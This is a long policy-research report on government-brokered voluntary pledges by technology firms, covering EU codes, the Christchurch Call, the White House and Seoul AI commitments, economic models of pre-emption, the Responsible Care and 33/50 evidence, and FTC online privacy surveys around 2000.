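# Precedents for Government-Brokered Voluntary Commitments by Technology Companies

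## What a government-brokered pledge is, and eight that came before AI

A government-brokered pledge is a public promise by companies that a government negotiated, convened or demanded. Breaking the promise carries no legal penalty in itself. The companies and organisations that formally join a pledge are its signatories. Such pledges became prominent in artificial intelligence in July 2023, when seven US developers agreed to safeguards "brokered by" the Biden administration, as PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) reported. Governments in the United States, Europe, Australia and New Zealand had been obtaining similar promises from technology companies since the late 1990s, on privacy, hate speech, terrorist content, dangerous products and disinformation. Other industries made such promises even earlier. *The platform governance triangle* (Gorwa, 2019) cites a code of conduct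 that the World Health Organization agreed with Nestlé in 1984, after a consumer boycott lasting several years.

The definition includes the words "as such" because breaking a pledge can lead to legal action even though the pledge itself creates no offence. In the United States, a company that publishes a privacy promise and then breaks it may face a case from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, for deceiving customers.

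### Self-regulation, co-regulation and law

The Council of Europe's *Content Moderation* (2021), a guidance note for its member states, defines pure self-regulation as voluntary measures that companies take without government encouragement. Twitter's Trust and Safety Council, which the company set up in 2016, is a fair example. Twitter chose the fifty or so member groups and, as Gorwa notes, published almost nothing about what the council did.

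Law is at the other end. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 made social networks with more than two million German users liable if they failed to remove illegal content quickly. A year earlier, the European Commission had obtained a promise from some of the same companies to remove similar content quickly, but they faced no legal penalty for breaking it.

Co-regulation lies between the two, but its definitions differ. In the narrower sense, companies write or adopt a code and a law gives that code some legal effect. This is close to the official EU definition in the European Parliament's *Better law making. Interinstitutional agreement* (2003), under which a legislative act entrusts recognised parties in the field with pursuing its objectives. The Council of Europe uses the word much more widely, to include anything companies do after a state negotiates with them or encourages them,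 and treats self-regulation and regulation as two ends of one continuum. It is probably right about the continuum, but its definition makes every government-brokered pledge co-regulation from the first day. Only the narrower sense can be used to mark when a promise acquires legal consequences.

Several of the European pledges gained legal consequences through the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms. The DSA requires very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content. The Commission and national regulators can formally recognise a voluntary code as a DSA code of conduct. A platform that joins may then cite its compliance with the code as a way of reducing a risk, but must pay for a yearly independent audit of its promises. If a platform refuses to join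 without explanation, the Commission may count that against it.

Recognition does not make a code a statute. Companies still write it, and the Commission's formal role is to "encourage and facilitate". Interface's *Soft Law, Hard Risks?* (2025), a think-tank brief, notes that following a code does not by itself establish compliance with the DSA, and that platforms can still opt out of clauses they dislike. Griffin (2024), in *Codes of Conduct in the Digital Services Act*, still considers the word "voluntary" arguably disingenuous, because the largest platforms must either join or persuade the regulator that other measures work equally well, which makes joining close to unavoidable.

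### Why each side agrees

The most obvious reason for governments to seek voluntary commitments is speed. A gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch in March 2019, and by May the prime minister of New Zealand and the president of France had won the large platforms' support for a set of commitments on terrorist content. Legislation usually takes longer. Commission documents that Gorwa quotes recommend codes as a way "to react fast and pragmatically". The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the AI promises a "bridge to government action" while officials drafted an executive order.

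Governments also use pledges where they cannot easily legislate. In practice, industries lobby against bills, the companies often have their headquarters abroad, and regulators know little about how the services work inside. There are also constitutional limits. Most disinformation is legal speech, and a law ordering platforms to delete it would run into guarantees of free expression, but a company enforcing its own terms of service has much more freedom to remove it. Interface lists the ability to address harmful but lawful content among the advantages of codes. That ability is also the most obvious objection to them, because a government may use informal pressure to obtain what it could not have enacted. The EU institutions recognised this danger in a 2003 agreement, which ruled out self-regulation and co-regulation "where fundamental rights or important political options are at stake".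 That description fits codes on hate speech and disinformation fairly well. The agreement is no longer in force, and the Council of Europe observes that its successor does not mention either method.

Companies want to avoid rules or to shape them. A regulatory threat is the chance, as companies see it, that binding rules will follow if they refuse the pledge or if it fails. Signing may lower that chance. It also gives a company a say, alongside officials and competitors, in what counts as "responsible" conduct, and the agreed standard will lack the sanctions of a statute. A regulatory threat can also lead companies to make commitments without a government broker. Yahoo, Google and Microsoft helped to found the Global Network Initiative, a body on privacy and free expression that kept governments out of its discussions, in 2008, after members of the US Congress had been considering a bill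 on how American firms should behave under foreign censorship.

Drawing on the legal scholar Natasha Tusikov, Gorwa argues that companies sign EU codes under the threat of legislation, so the codes are voluntary more in form than in practice. Gorwa adds that the companies must still have preferred the code to their alternative, or they would have held out. A company that signs to avoid a worse law benefits from signing, but it has a reason to do only enough to prevent that law.

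Signing a pledge also lets a company present itself as responsible, which takes little effort if nobody looks closely. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists ways this can go wrong: a company may claim to take part but implement nothing, implement only some of the promises, or implement them in a form that outsiders cannot verify. A company that takes the credit or protection of a pledge without doing the work is a free rider. The paper also describes advantages of voluntary measures, including that companies can try different methods and follow one set of practices across countries with different legal systems.

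Many of these bargains were negotiated without anyone to speak for users. Gorwa finds that civil society groups had little or no part in most of the EU negotiations between states and firms, and least of all in those that led to the hate speech code. Yet governments later relied on such groups to test whether the companies were keeping their commitments.

### The eight arrangements

The table uses two technical terms. A hash is a short code computed from a file that lets companies recognise copies without exchanging the file itself. A monitoring exercise is a timed test in which outside groups report content to platforms and record how the platforms respond.

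| Arrangement | Year | Broker | Main promise | Who checks | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US online privacy self-regulation | Late 1990s | FTC and Commerce Department | Tell users what data a site collects and give them choices | FTC and academic surveys of websites | Company policies remain; the FTC can act on broken ones |
| EU hate speech code | 2016 | European Commission | Review most valid reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours | Outside groups, in monitoring exercises; now also auditors | DSA code of conduct since January 2025 |
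| Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism | 2017 | Four companies, under pressure from European governments | Share hashes of terrorist content | Mainly the forum's own reports | Separate non-profit body |
| EU Product Safety Pledge | 2018 | European Commission | Take down dangerous products within two working days of an official notice | Company figures, which the Commission publishes | Wider version since 2023; EU law now covers much of it |
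| EU disinformation code | 2018 | European Commission | Disclose political advertising, act on fake accounts, open data to researchers | Company reports, which outsiders assess; now also auditors | DSA code of conduct since July 2025 |
| Christchurch Call | 2019 | New Zealand and France | Eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online | No standing auditor | A foundation has run it since 2024 |
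| Australia's disinformation code | 2021 | Australian government | Reduce harm from false content and report every year | Industry association and media regulator | Voluntary; the government dropped a bill to back it in 2024 |
| US Secure by Design pledge | 2024 | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Show progress on seven software security goals within a year | Companies' own progress statements | Voluntary; 367 signatories in June 2026 |

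Some of these fit the definition less well than others. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube created the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, and Gorwa classes it as an industry body. It belongs here because it grew out of government pressure and took up work that the four firms had already promised the Commission in the hate speech code. American privacy self-regulation was a policy rather than a single document with signatories. Officials asked an industry to regulate itself and repeatedly checked whether it had.

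Secure by Design also came after the first White House AI pledges, by ten months. Security Magazine's *CISA announces secure by design pledges from leading tech providers* (2024) dates its launch, with 68 software makers, to May 2024. It is more a parallel to the AI pledges than a precedent, since both came from the same administration, which preferred to ask companies to act before ordering them to. The figure of 367 signatories comes from a security vendor's blog post, Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal*. A company can sign without having finished any of the work. CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* page describes the commitment as a "good-faith effort" and says the agency endorses none of the companies listed.

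### The AI commitments

The AI pledges considered here came in two sets. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight promises: to attack one's own systems before release to find flaws ("red-teaming"), share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), reward outsiders who report weaknesses, help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on what models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September and Apple in July 2024. The text calls the promises "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies said they intended to keep them until regulation covered substantially the same issues. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody created a mechanism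 to monitor the promises. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea secured the other set at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, from 16 organisations, including firms from China and the United Arab Emirates. According to AGORA's copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), these signatories reaffirmed the substance of the White House list and also promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France; set thresholds beyond which a severe risk becomes intolerable; and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Outsiders can check whether a company has published a framework by the deadline, which is harder to do for a promise to "invest in cybersecurity" that doesn't specify how much.

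### Activity and outcome

EU DisinfoLab (2026), a research group that has long criticised the EU disinformation code, explains why counts of labels, deleted posts and banned accounts are such weak evidence of whether the code works. In its example, a platform announces that it stopped ten harmful incidents last year. The number would be the same whether the platform had stopped every incident or missed another ninety.

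A year later in the bad case, the platform stops 20 incidents and accurately reports that it has doubled its efforts. But the total number of incidents has risen from 100 to 400, so the number that get through has risen from 90 to 380, and the share stopped has fallen from 10 per cent to 5.

Activity measures count what a company did, such as posts removed or reports published, while outcome measures show whether the harm shrank. An outcome measure for disinformation, according to EU DisinfoLab, would be whether the people spreading it lose reach, revenue and influence. Most pledges use activity measures because companies can easily produce them from their own records. Outcome measures need an estimate of the total amount of harm, which the company may not have and an outsider usually cannot get. The Council of Europe warns governments that the speed and number of deletions do not necessarily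 show that a measure works. Counting deletions also creates a perverse incentive, since a platform can raise its count by deleting content that broke no rule.

Monitoring exercises fall somewhere in the middle. If testers report 200 posts and the platform removes 140, the removal rate is 70 per cent. The denominator is known, but the testers chose which posts to report. The rate therefore measures only how the platform treated the testers' reports during the exercise, and doesn't cover posts that nobody reported.

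Even a good outcome measure would not show whether the pledge caused the change. Harm may shrink because a fashion passed, a war ended or a company did what it had planned to do anyway. Wang and colleagues therefore want signatories to disclose what they changed relative to what they would have done without the pledge. That is a lot to expect from a company's own report, but without some such comparison readers cannot tell whether a kept promise had any effect.

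### Four questions for each case

The same four questions apply to every arrangement in the table: who checks, what the checks found, who left, and what became law.

The first question is who checks whether companies keep their pledges, because the answer limits what anyone can find. Drawing on research into self-regulation in the food industry, the Council of Europe lists the features of successful schemes: transparency about targets and about who holds power; clear, independently verified benchmarks; compulsory public reporting and audits, with sanctions for failure; and continuing independent oversight. Few of the eight pledges began with more than one or two of these. How much weight a finding deserves also depends on who checked, since a test purchase by an outsider is stronger evidence than a company's own progress statement.

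Departures matter because the freedom to leave makes a pledge voluntary, and because a company's exit shows how burdensome it considered membership. Twitter left the EU disinformation code in 2023, while other companies stayed but withdrew from particular promises. A list of current signatories does not record either kind of withdrawal.

Whether a pledge became law is the hardest of the four answers to interpret. A legislature may write a pledge into statute because it worked and the remaining companies should follow, or because it failed and lawmakers lost patience. It may also do nothing, either because the pledge solved the problem or because the pledge removed the pressure to solve it. Telling these cases apart requires the answers to the other three questions and some account of how the threat of legislation affects a company that can make a pledge instead.

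## Theory and controlled studies of pledges made under threat of law

In the 1990s, economists worked out how the threat of legislation should affect a company that can make a voluntary pledge instead, mostly with polluting factories in mind. Researchers have since been able to test these predictions by comparing factories that joined voluntary programs with similar ones that didn't, because American factories must report their toxic releases either way. Almost no studies of this kind exist for technology pledges.

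### The price of avoiding a law

The usual starting point is the bargaining model that Segerson and Miceli set out in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). A regulator offers a company a standard to meet voluntarily. If the company agrees, no law follows. If it refuses, the legislature may or may not pass one. Call the cost of the law to the company L, the probability that it passes p, and the cost of the pledge c. The company accepts when

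c ≤ p × L

If the law would cost the company 100 and has a 0.4 chance of passing, refusing to pledge costs 40 on average, so any pledge that costs up to 40 is worth making. If an election later cuts the probability to 0.1, refusing costs only 10. A company that promised to spend 40 then has a reason to spend only 10, and the pledge carries no penalty that would make it spend the rest.

The regulator can make the same calculation. If it thinks the law has a 40 per cent chance of passing, it should accept any pledge that delivers more than 40 per cent of the law's net benefit, so a pledge can be considerably weaker than the law and still be worth accepting. Both sides may gain, because a company that chooses its own methods can often meet a standard more cheaply. Segerson and Miceli's working paper *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997) emphasises this advantage.

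The formula assumes that signing removes the threat of a law, which governments seldom promise. If a law would cost the company 100 and signing only lowers its probability from 0.4 to 0.3, signing saves an expected 10 rather than 40, and the company should spend no more than 10 on the pledge. So a company may do very little because it thinks a law is unlikely, or because it thinks a law is coming anyway. The White House gave companies the second reason by presenting its AI commitments as a stopgap until the government acted. The formula also leaves out what a company gains from customers or staff who approve of the pledge, which would continue after a change of government.

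### Doing just enough

Segerson and Miceli treat the probability of a law as given. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (a 1998 working paper by Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, published in a journal in 2000), companies can change that probability. A law passes only if the public organises to demand one, which takes effort and money. People have to find out what the pollution does to them, agree on what to ask for, and then lobby against companies that lobby back. Companies move first. In what economists call pre-emption, they can clean up voluntarily until a law would add too little to make a campaign worthwhile.

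In a simplified version, suppose a law would be worth 100 to the public and a campaign for it would cost 30. If companies voluntarily provide benefits worth slightly more than 70, the public has no reason to campaign. If the campaign costs 60, slightly more than 40 is enough. If it costs more than 100, the public won't campaign even if companies do nothing. When campaigning is very cheap, pre-empting the law may cost companies so much that they prefer to do nothing voluntarily and fight the law instead.

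Maxwell and colleagues are fairly favourable to pre-emption. The public could still have campaigned and chose not to, so under their assumptions it must be at least as well off as it would have been after the political fight. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, in which a lobbying contest between environmentalists and polluters determines the probability of a law, also concludes that voluntary agreements improve welfare. But Maxwell and colleagues assume that the public can see the voluntary measures and that companies cannot reverse them, as when a company builds a cleaner process into its plant. Their favourable conclusion no longer follows if a company can reverse its measures after the campaign has ended.

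They also tested whether firms cut pollution more where the threat of regulation was stronger. Their data covered releases of 17 toxic chemicals in US states from 1987 to 1992, per dollar of goods shipped by the main industries that emit them. No regulation then limited these chemicals, yet total releases fell by 40 per cent. They used membership per head of two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, as a proxy for the threat of regulation. Environmentalists may prefer to live in clean states, so the researchers replaced each state's actual membership with a figure predicted from education, voting and other characteristics. States with higher predicted membership had significantly lower releases. This fits the theory, but educated states that vote Democratic may differ in other ways that affect factories, and local customers may have influenced the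 factories as much as the prospect of a law did.

Metal finishing allows a more direct comparison because the industry faced both a voluntary programme and a threat of regulation. *Evaluating the role of EPA policy levers* (Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton, 2008) examined how each affected emissions. A Boston College brief on research into the same question, *Evaluating the role of voluntary programs vs. the threat of environmental regulation*, reports that voluntary commitments had little effect on emissions, while the threat of regulation reduced them significantly. Segerson's review *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (2018) lists several scholars who think voluntary approaches work best when backed by a strong threat, including Coglianese and Nash, who wrote *Motivating Without Mandates*.

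### Free riders and poor performers

A legislature usually threatens a whole industry, which gives each company a reason to leave the work to the others. Suppose ten identical companies face the law from the earlier example, and the legislature will drop it if eight of them spend 30 each on a pledge. Each of the eight has a reason to stay, because leaving would save it 30 but bring back an expected cost of 40. The other two pay nothing and get the same protection. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) formally derives a similar result for an industry under threat of an emissions tax, in which the agreement survives free riding because a subgroup of companies still finds it worthwhile to take part. Maxwell and colleagues find that companies acting separately can still pre-empt a law, though in fewer circumstances than companies that coordinate.

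The example assumes that everybody can see who has spent the 30. If nobody can, the cheapest course is to sign and do nothing. Late joiners should be especially tempted to do this, because a ninth company adds nothing to the industry's protection and so has little reason to join except for the reputation of membership.

That reputation is probably most valuable to the companies with the worst records, since campaigners, plaintiffs and inspectors are most likely to target them. After an accident, a member can say it was following accepted practice. If no one expels members who fall short, a pledge should therefore attract a disproportionate number of poor performers, a problem economists call adverse selection.

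Some scholars of organisations expect the opposite, that members will improve faster than outsiders even without penalties. They argue that members can shame laggards in private meetings, come to share new norms, and learn low-cost improvements from one another, and that the worst performers have the most to learn.

### Responsible Care

King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) tested these two views on the American chemical industry. Its trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created the Responsible Care programme in 1989, after the Bhopal accident in India had killed thousands and the industry's public standing had collapsed. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations impose environmental codes only in industries that people already regard as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control. Responsible Care contained over 100 management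 practices but no emission limits, and companies assessed their own progress each year. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". By the time of the study, the association had not expelled anyone for failing to meet the requirements.

The sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's releases with what they would expect for its size and line of business.

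Companies that were dirty by this measure were more likely to be members in 1990. On its own this is weak evidence of adverse selection, because the programme was a condition of belonging to a trade association that dates from 1872, and many members had presumably joined for other reasons. Companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 are a better test, because they knew the programme came with membership. They were also dirtier than the companies that stayed out, but the relationship was about half as strong. King and Lenox found no sign that the membership was getting worse over time or that clean companies were leaving.

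Members' relative emissions improved more slowly than those of non-members, by 0.045 a year on the study's scale, or about a ninth of a standard deviation. When King and Lenox controlled for all fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That method uses only data from companies that joined or left during the period, of which there were few. The study therefore provides good evidence that members did not improve faster than non-members, but weaker evidence that they improved more slowly.

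A before-and-after comparison gives a similar result. After 1990 the annual rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, against less than 2 for members. Measured plant by plant, the increases were 13 and about 6 points. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so an association that published only its members' totals would probably have reported progress. King and Lenox note that the programme may also have drawn attention to the companies outside it and pushed them to improve. If so, comparing members with non-members understates the programme's benefit.

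King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's safety body. The institute twice gave its assessments to the government regulator, which inspected the plants and in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggest that a scheme without its own sanctions needs "informed outsiders" who can impose them. King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, from the Tuck School of Business, that a federal report credited their research with directly helping to improve Responsible Care, which had begun without effective outside inspection.

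### The 33/50 programme

Responsible Care was an industry's own scheme. The 33/50 programme of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is closer to a government-brokered pledge, though Resources' *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work* notes that agencies generally do not negotiate the terms of such programmes. In 1991 the EPA began writing to chief executives to ask them to help cut national releases of 17 chemicals by 33 per cent by 1992 and 50 per cent by 1995. About 1,300 companies agreed. They set no compulsory targets of their own and faced no penalty for dropping out. The EPA announced that the country had reached the 50 per cent goal a year early, but it measured from 1988, so the total included cuts that companies had made before the EPA asked for any.

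Khanna and Damon (*EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program*, 1999) studied chemical companies from 1991 to 1993. They corrected for companies choosing whether to join and found that participation led to a statistically significant fall in releases. Participation lowered companies' return on investment at the time but raised their expected long-run profitability.

Later studies disagree. According to Innes and Sam (2008), an earlier company-level analysis by Vidovic and Khanna found that the effect vanished after allowing for changes common to all companies in each year. (This is Neha Khanna; the co-author of the 1999 study is Madhu Khanna.) Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick* *Effective?*, then turned to individual plants. Their raw figures show how much depends on the choice of comparison group:

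| Group compared, 1991–1995 | Fall in releases, participants | Fall in releases, non-participants |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly owned companies in the main sample | 42.4% | 43.6% |
| All companies in the EPA's records | 41.8% | 30.4% |
| Plants in the main sample | 46.3% | 42.8% |
| Plants in a wider sample | 50.9% | 38.6% |

The main sample had 2,034 plants, all owned by companies that had joined, and 126 of the plants had made their own commitments. Vidovic and Khanna reasoned that a company got the publicity whether or not a particular plant made a commitment, so a difference between plants with and without one would show what a commitment achieves without a reward. They controlled for past emissions, inspections and local conditions, and concluded that participation had no detectable effect.

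In the main sample, the first of the three main models puts participants' releases about 43 per cent lower, but the margin of error runs from a 75 per cent reduction to an increase of nearly 30 per cent. In the third, which accounts for inspections, the reduction is statistically significant. The main sample has too few participating plants to rule out a large effect. The wider sample is more persuasive because it has 792 participants among 8,583 plants and still shows no significant effect in any of the main models.

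*Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Bi and Khanna, 2012) also used plant-level data but found the reverse, that participants cut releases significantly faster. When Vidovic and Khanna applied the method from an earlier version of that paper to their own data, participants appeared, if anything, to have increased their emissions. The dispute is unresolved, but even in the comparisons most favourable to the programme, participants' reductions were only 11 to 13 percentage points larger than those of non-participants, whose releases fell by 30 to 40 per cent without any pledge.

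Reviews of other environmental programmes are not much more encouraging. Environmental Protection's *Study: Voluntary Programs Fall Short of Expectations* (2008) reports that Darnall and Sides pooled nine studies covering more than 30,000 companies and found disappointing results. Darnall's explanation was that companies outside a programme may set themselves harder and more specific goals than the programme requires.

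### Late joiners and expulsion

The prediction about late joiners has some support from Climate Challenge, a program in which American electric utilities promised the Department of Energy that they would reduce greenhouse gases between 1995 and 2000. In *Voluntary agreements to improve environmental quality*, Delmas and Montes‐Sancho (2010) found that early joiners were more likely to cooperate in substance and late joiners were more likely to cooperate only symbolically. An earlier version, *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality: Are late joiners the free riders?*, adds that symbolic members may endanger the whole agreement.

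Joining early did not necessarily make a utility more serious. Delmas and Montes‐Sancho attribute the difference between early and late joiners to the different pressures they faced, so the date of joining may largely indicate how much pressure a company was under. Early signatories' higher scores on the White House AI commitments may likewise reflect pressure rather than an effect of signing early.

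The main evidence on expulsion comes from Lenox and Nash (2003), who compared four trade-association programmes. They found that some programmes attracted dirtier companies than average and others cleaner ones, and they linked the difference to whether the association would expel members who broke the rules. With only four programmes, the effect of sanctions is hard to separate from other differences between the industries. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, draws on that study and treats adverse selection and free riding as problems that public policy could help solve. A later study of website privacy seals also found adverse selection in a technology scheme.

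Public scrutiny may partly substitute for expulsion. In research by Zhang and Neha Khanna, summarised by Penn State, greater scrutiny meant that fewer participants free-rode on a programme's reputation, so the programme had a larger effect on emissions. Penalties agreed among participants may be less useful. *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim, 2025) had participants play an economic game about carbon emissions in which they could pledge targets, pay fines for missing them and evaluate one another. The agreements did not reduce emissions. The game resembles a climate treaty more than an industry pledge, because the players faced no threat of legislation if they failed.

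### What carries over to technology companies

The incentives in these studies apply to technology companies better than the measurements do. A technology company also weighs a pledge against the law it might avoid, and technology pledges rarely provide for expulsion. King and Lenox also make a point that applies well beyond the chemical industry. Fishermen who agree to limit their catch are protecting the fish they live on, but chemical companies were protecting their shared reputation, which an association can defend by changing what people believe rather than what its members do.

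Responsible Care had well over a hundred members in an industry of about 1,500 companies, whereas only seven developers made the first White House AI commitments. Free riding should be less of a problem in a small group, where one or two large companies may care enough about the result to bear most of the cost and everyone can see which companies have not joined. But if nearly all the leading companies sign, researchers have no similar non-members to compare them with.

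The environmental studies also relied on a public register that had recorded the same chemicals at members' and non-members' plants since before the 33/50 programme began. Vidovic and Khanna chose a twenty-year-old programme for this reason, citing evidence that companies had reported their greenhouse gas reductions selectively when disclosure was voluntary. No comparable register records how much disinformation each platform carries or how many flaws each software maker ships. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. In the pre-emption model, a register also strengthens the threat of legislation, because campaigners no longer have to pay to find out what companies are doing.

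Finally, much of what technology companies promise is easy to undo. A factory that has replaced a toxic solvent or installed new equipment often keeps the change after the threat of a law has ended, because changing back costs money. A platform can dismiss its moderators or close a research database within weeks, and usually saves money by doing so. So when the probability of a law falls from 0.4 to 0.1, a technology company is more likely than a chemical plant to cut its effort from 40 to 10.

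## Website surveys and enforcement cases: online privacy in the United States

The FTC held its first workshop on online privacy in April 1995. For the next five years it told Congress that it preferred self-regulation to a law, except where children were concerned. Its staff also surveyed websites and counted how many met a published standard, which is more than most governments have done to check the pledges they asked for.

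The FTC based its standard on principles for handling personal records set out in a 1973 US government report, and on later codes. It condensed these into four principles. Notice means telling people what a site collects and why. Choice means letting them refuse further uses of their data, access means letting them see and correct it, and security means protecting it. The FTC treated enforcement as a fifth principle, since the other four depend on it.

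### Three surveys of websites

In March 1998 forty staff members spent two weeks visiting 1,402 commercial sites. Landesberg, Levin and colleagues (1998) reported in *Privacy Online* that 92 per cent of the main random sample collected personal information, and 14 per cent told visitors anything about what happened to it. The staff used a lenient standard, counting even "Click here to be on our mailing list" as a disclosure because it implied at least one use of the data. Only one site in that sample claimed to offer choice, access and security and also addressed whether it passed data to other companies.

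Mary Culnan of Georgetown University ran two more surveys in March 1999, which industry paid for, and the FTC repeated its own survey in early 2000. The table combines figures from *Self-Regulation and Privacy Online* (Landesberg and Mazzarella, 1999) and the FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000).

| | Random, 1998 | Random, 1999 | Random, 2000 | Most popular, 1998 | Most popular, 1999 | Most popular, 2000 |
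|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sites in sample | 674 | 361 | 335 | 111 | 100 | 91 |
| Collect personal information | 92% | 93% | 97% | 97% | 99% | 99% |
| Any privacy disclosure | 14% | 66% | 88% | 71% | 93% | 100% |
| Privacy policy | 2% | 44% | 62% | 44% | 81% | 97% |
| Some disclosure on all four principles | – | 10% | 20% | – | 22% | 42% |

The jump from 14 to 66 per cent in a single year is partly an artefact of changes in the sample. The 1998 sample came from all American commercial sites likely to interest consumers, the 1999 sample from the 7,500 busiest servers, and the 2000 sample from sites with at least 39,000 visitors a month. Busier sites were more likely to post something about privacy. Landesberg and Mazzarella warned against comparing the 1998 and 1999 figures directly, although the FTC put all three years on one chart in 2000. The figures for the most popular sites are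 easier to compare, and they show real improvement. Nearly all of these sites had a privacy policy by 2000, against fewer than half two years earlier.

In 2000 the FTC also scored each principle separately, among the sites that collected information identifying a person.

| Principle | What earned credit | Random sample | Most popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | A privacy policy with some statement about what the site collects, how it uses the data and whether it discloses them | 55% | 89% |
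| Choice | Some choice about further messages and about sharing with other companies | 50% | 67% |
| Access | An offer to let people review, correct or delete at least one item | 43% | 83% |
| Security | Any statement about security | 55% | 74% |

Only 41 per cent of the random sample met even both notice and choice. ClickZ's *Most Sites Have Privacy Statements* gives the Georgetown survey's results for each principle as shares of the sites that had posted a disclosure. As shares of all sites that collected data, they are about 61 per cent for notice, 54 for choice, 28 for access and 32 for security. The apparent fall in notice between 1999 and 2000 probably reflects stricter marking, because the Georgetown survey required only one element of notice.

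All these figures measure what sites promised. The FTC acknowledged that a site could earn full marks in 2000 and still ignore its own policy. Staff did observe one kind of conduct directly, by checking whether a company other than the site tried to place a cookie, a small file that lets the company recognise the same browser later. Other companies tried to do this at 57 per cent of sites in the random sample, and only 22 per cent of those sites told visitors that it might happen. These were among the survey's worst results.

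### A request for a law, and its withdrawal

According to the Minnesota Daily's *Internet privacy rights*, Representative Billy Tauzin, who chaired a House subcommittee on consumer protection, told the industry in 1998 to write its own guidelines or risk having Congress do it. The only privacy law the FTC asked for that year was one to protect children. Its survey found that 89 per cent of children's sites collected personal information from children and 23 per cent told them to ask a parent first. Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act within four months.

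On adults' privacy, the FTC gave the industry more time in 1998 and again in 1999. In May 2000 it voted 3–2 to ask Congress for a general law that would have required commercial sites to follow all four principles, had an agency write detailed rules, and let industry programmes continue. The majority relied on the survey, which found that after several years of effort only a fifth of busy sites addressed all four principles even in part, and 8 per cent displayed a seal from a programme that monitored compliance.

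*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* called the report "embarrassingly flawed" and objected to abandoning self-regulation. Some of the FTC's own numbers supported that objection. People spend much of their time online at large sites, and when the FTC weighted its results by traffic, the figure for notice and choice rose from 41 to 58 per cent. Thomas Leary, another commissioner, took a middle position in *The Federal Trade Commission's May 2000 Report To Congress on Online Privacy* (2000). Leary wanted a law requiring only clear notice, and worried that the growing number of privacy statements could mislead people, because a site that mentions privacy may seem to protect it.

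The two sides also disagreed about the economic effects of privacy laws. Government Technology reported an estimate that new laws could cost American businesses as much as $30 billion. Sarah Andrews of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, replied that such studies seldom count the sales companies could gain by protecting customers. The FTC had cited an estimate that privacy worries cost online shops up to $2.8 billion in 1999, though both this figure and the $30 billion are little more than guesses.

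In October 2001 a new FTC chairman, Timothy Muris, withdrew the agency's support for a privacy law. In *Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference*, Muris (2001) argued that it was "too soon" to conclude that anyone could write a workable one, and pointed to a recent finance law that had made banks send customers "a blizzard of barely comprehensible privacy notices". Washington Technology's *Infotech and the Law* (2001) lists two further objections, that data collected offline could do as much harm and that a slowing internet economy should not bear new costs. Muris promised instead to increase the resources for privacy work by half and to pursue companies that broke their privacy policies.

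The argument about bank notices was good, but it also counted against self-regulation, because posting notices was most of what the industry had done. Muris nonetheless presented the websites' notices as a success, because 2 per cent of all sites had one in 1998 and virtually all of the most popular sites had one in 2000. This compares a random sample of sites with the most popular ones. Among popular sites alone, the share with a notice rose from 44 to 97 per cent.

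In *Statement of Commissioner Sheila Anthony on the Commission's Privacy Agenda*, Anthony (2001) supported the extra enforcement but said that Muris had not justified dropping the request for legislation, since the private sector as a whole was still failing to regulate itself. It is unclear how much the speech changed. eWeek's *FTC's Muris Says No to Privacy Legislation* reported that most people involved had expected Congress to vote on a privacy law, probably in 2002, but Government Technology reported that the bills were losing momentum even before the attacks of 11 September turned Congress's attention to terrorism.

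Muris did not oppose regulation in general. In the same speech, he proposed a national register of people who did not want sales calls, to replace a voluntary list that a marketing association ran. The register opened in 2003 and became one of the FTC's most popular measures.

### The Network Advertising Initiative

Advertising networks place advertisements on thousands of unrelated sites and can use cookies to follow one browser across all of them. Most people in 1999 had never heard of these companies and had no way to refuse them. That November, at a workshop the FTC held with the Commerce Department, eight networks announced the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI). Its principles followed "lengthy discussions" with officials, according to the FTC's *Online Profiling* (2000). Members promised to make the sites they worked with post notices, to let people opt out of profiling, and not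 to use identifiable medical or sensitive financial data. They also promised to submit to an independent enforcement programme or, failing that, to audits with published results.

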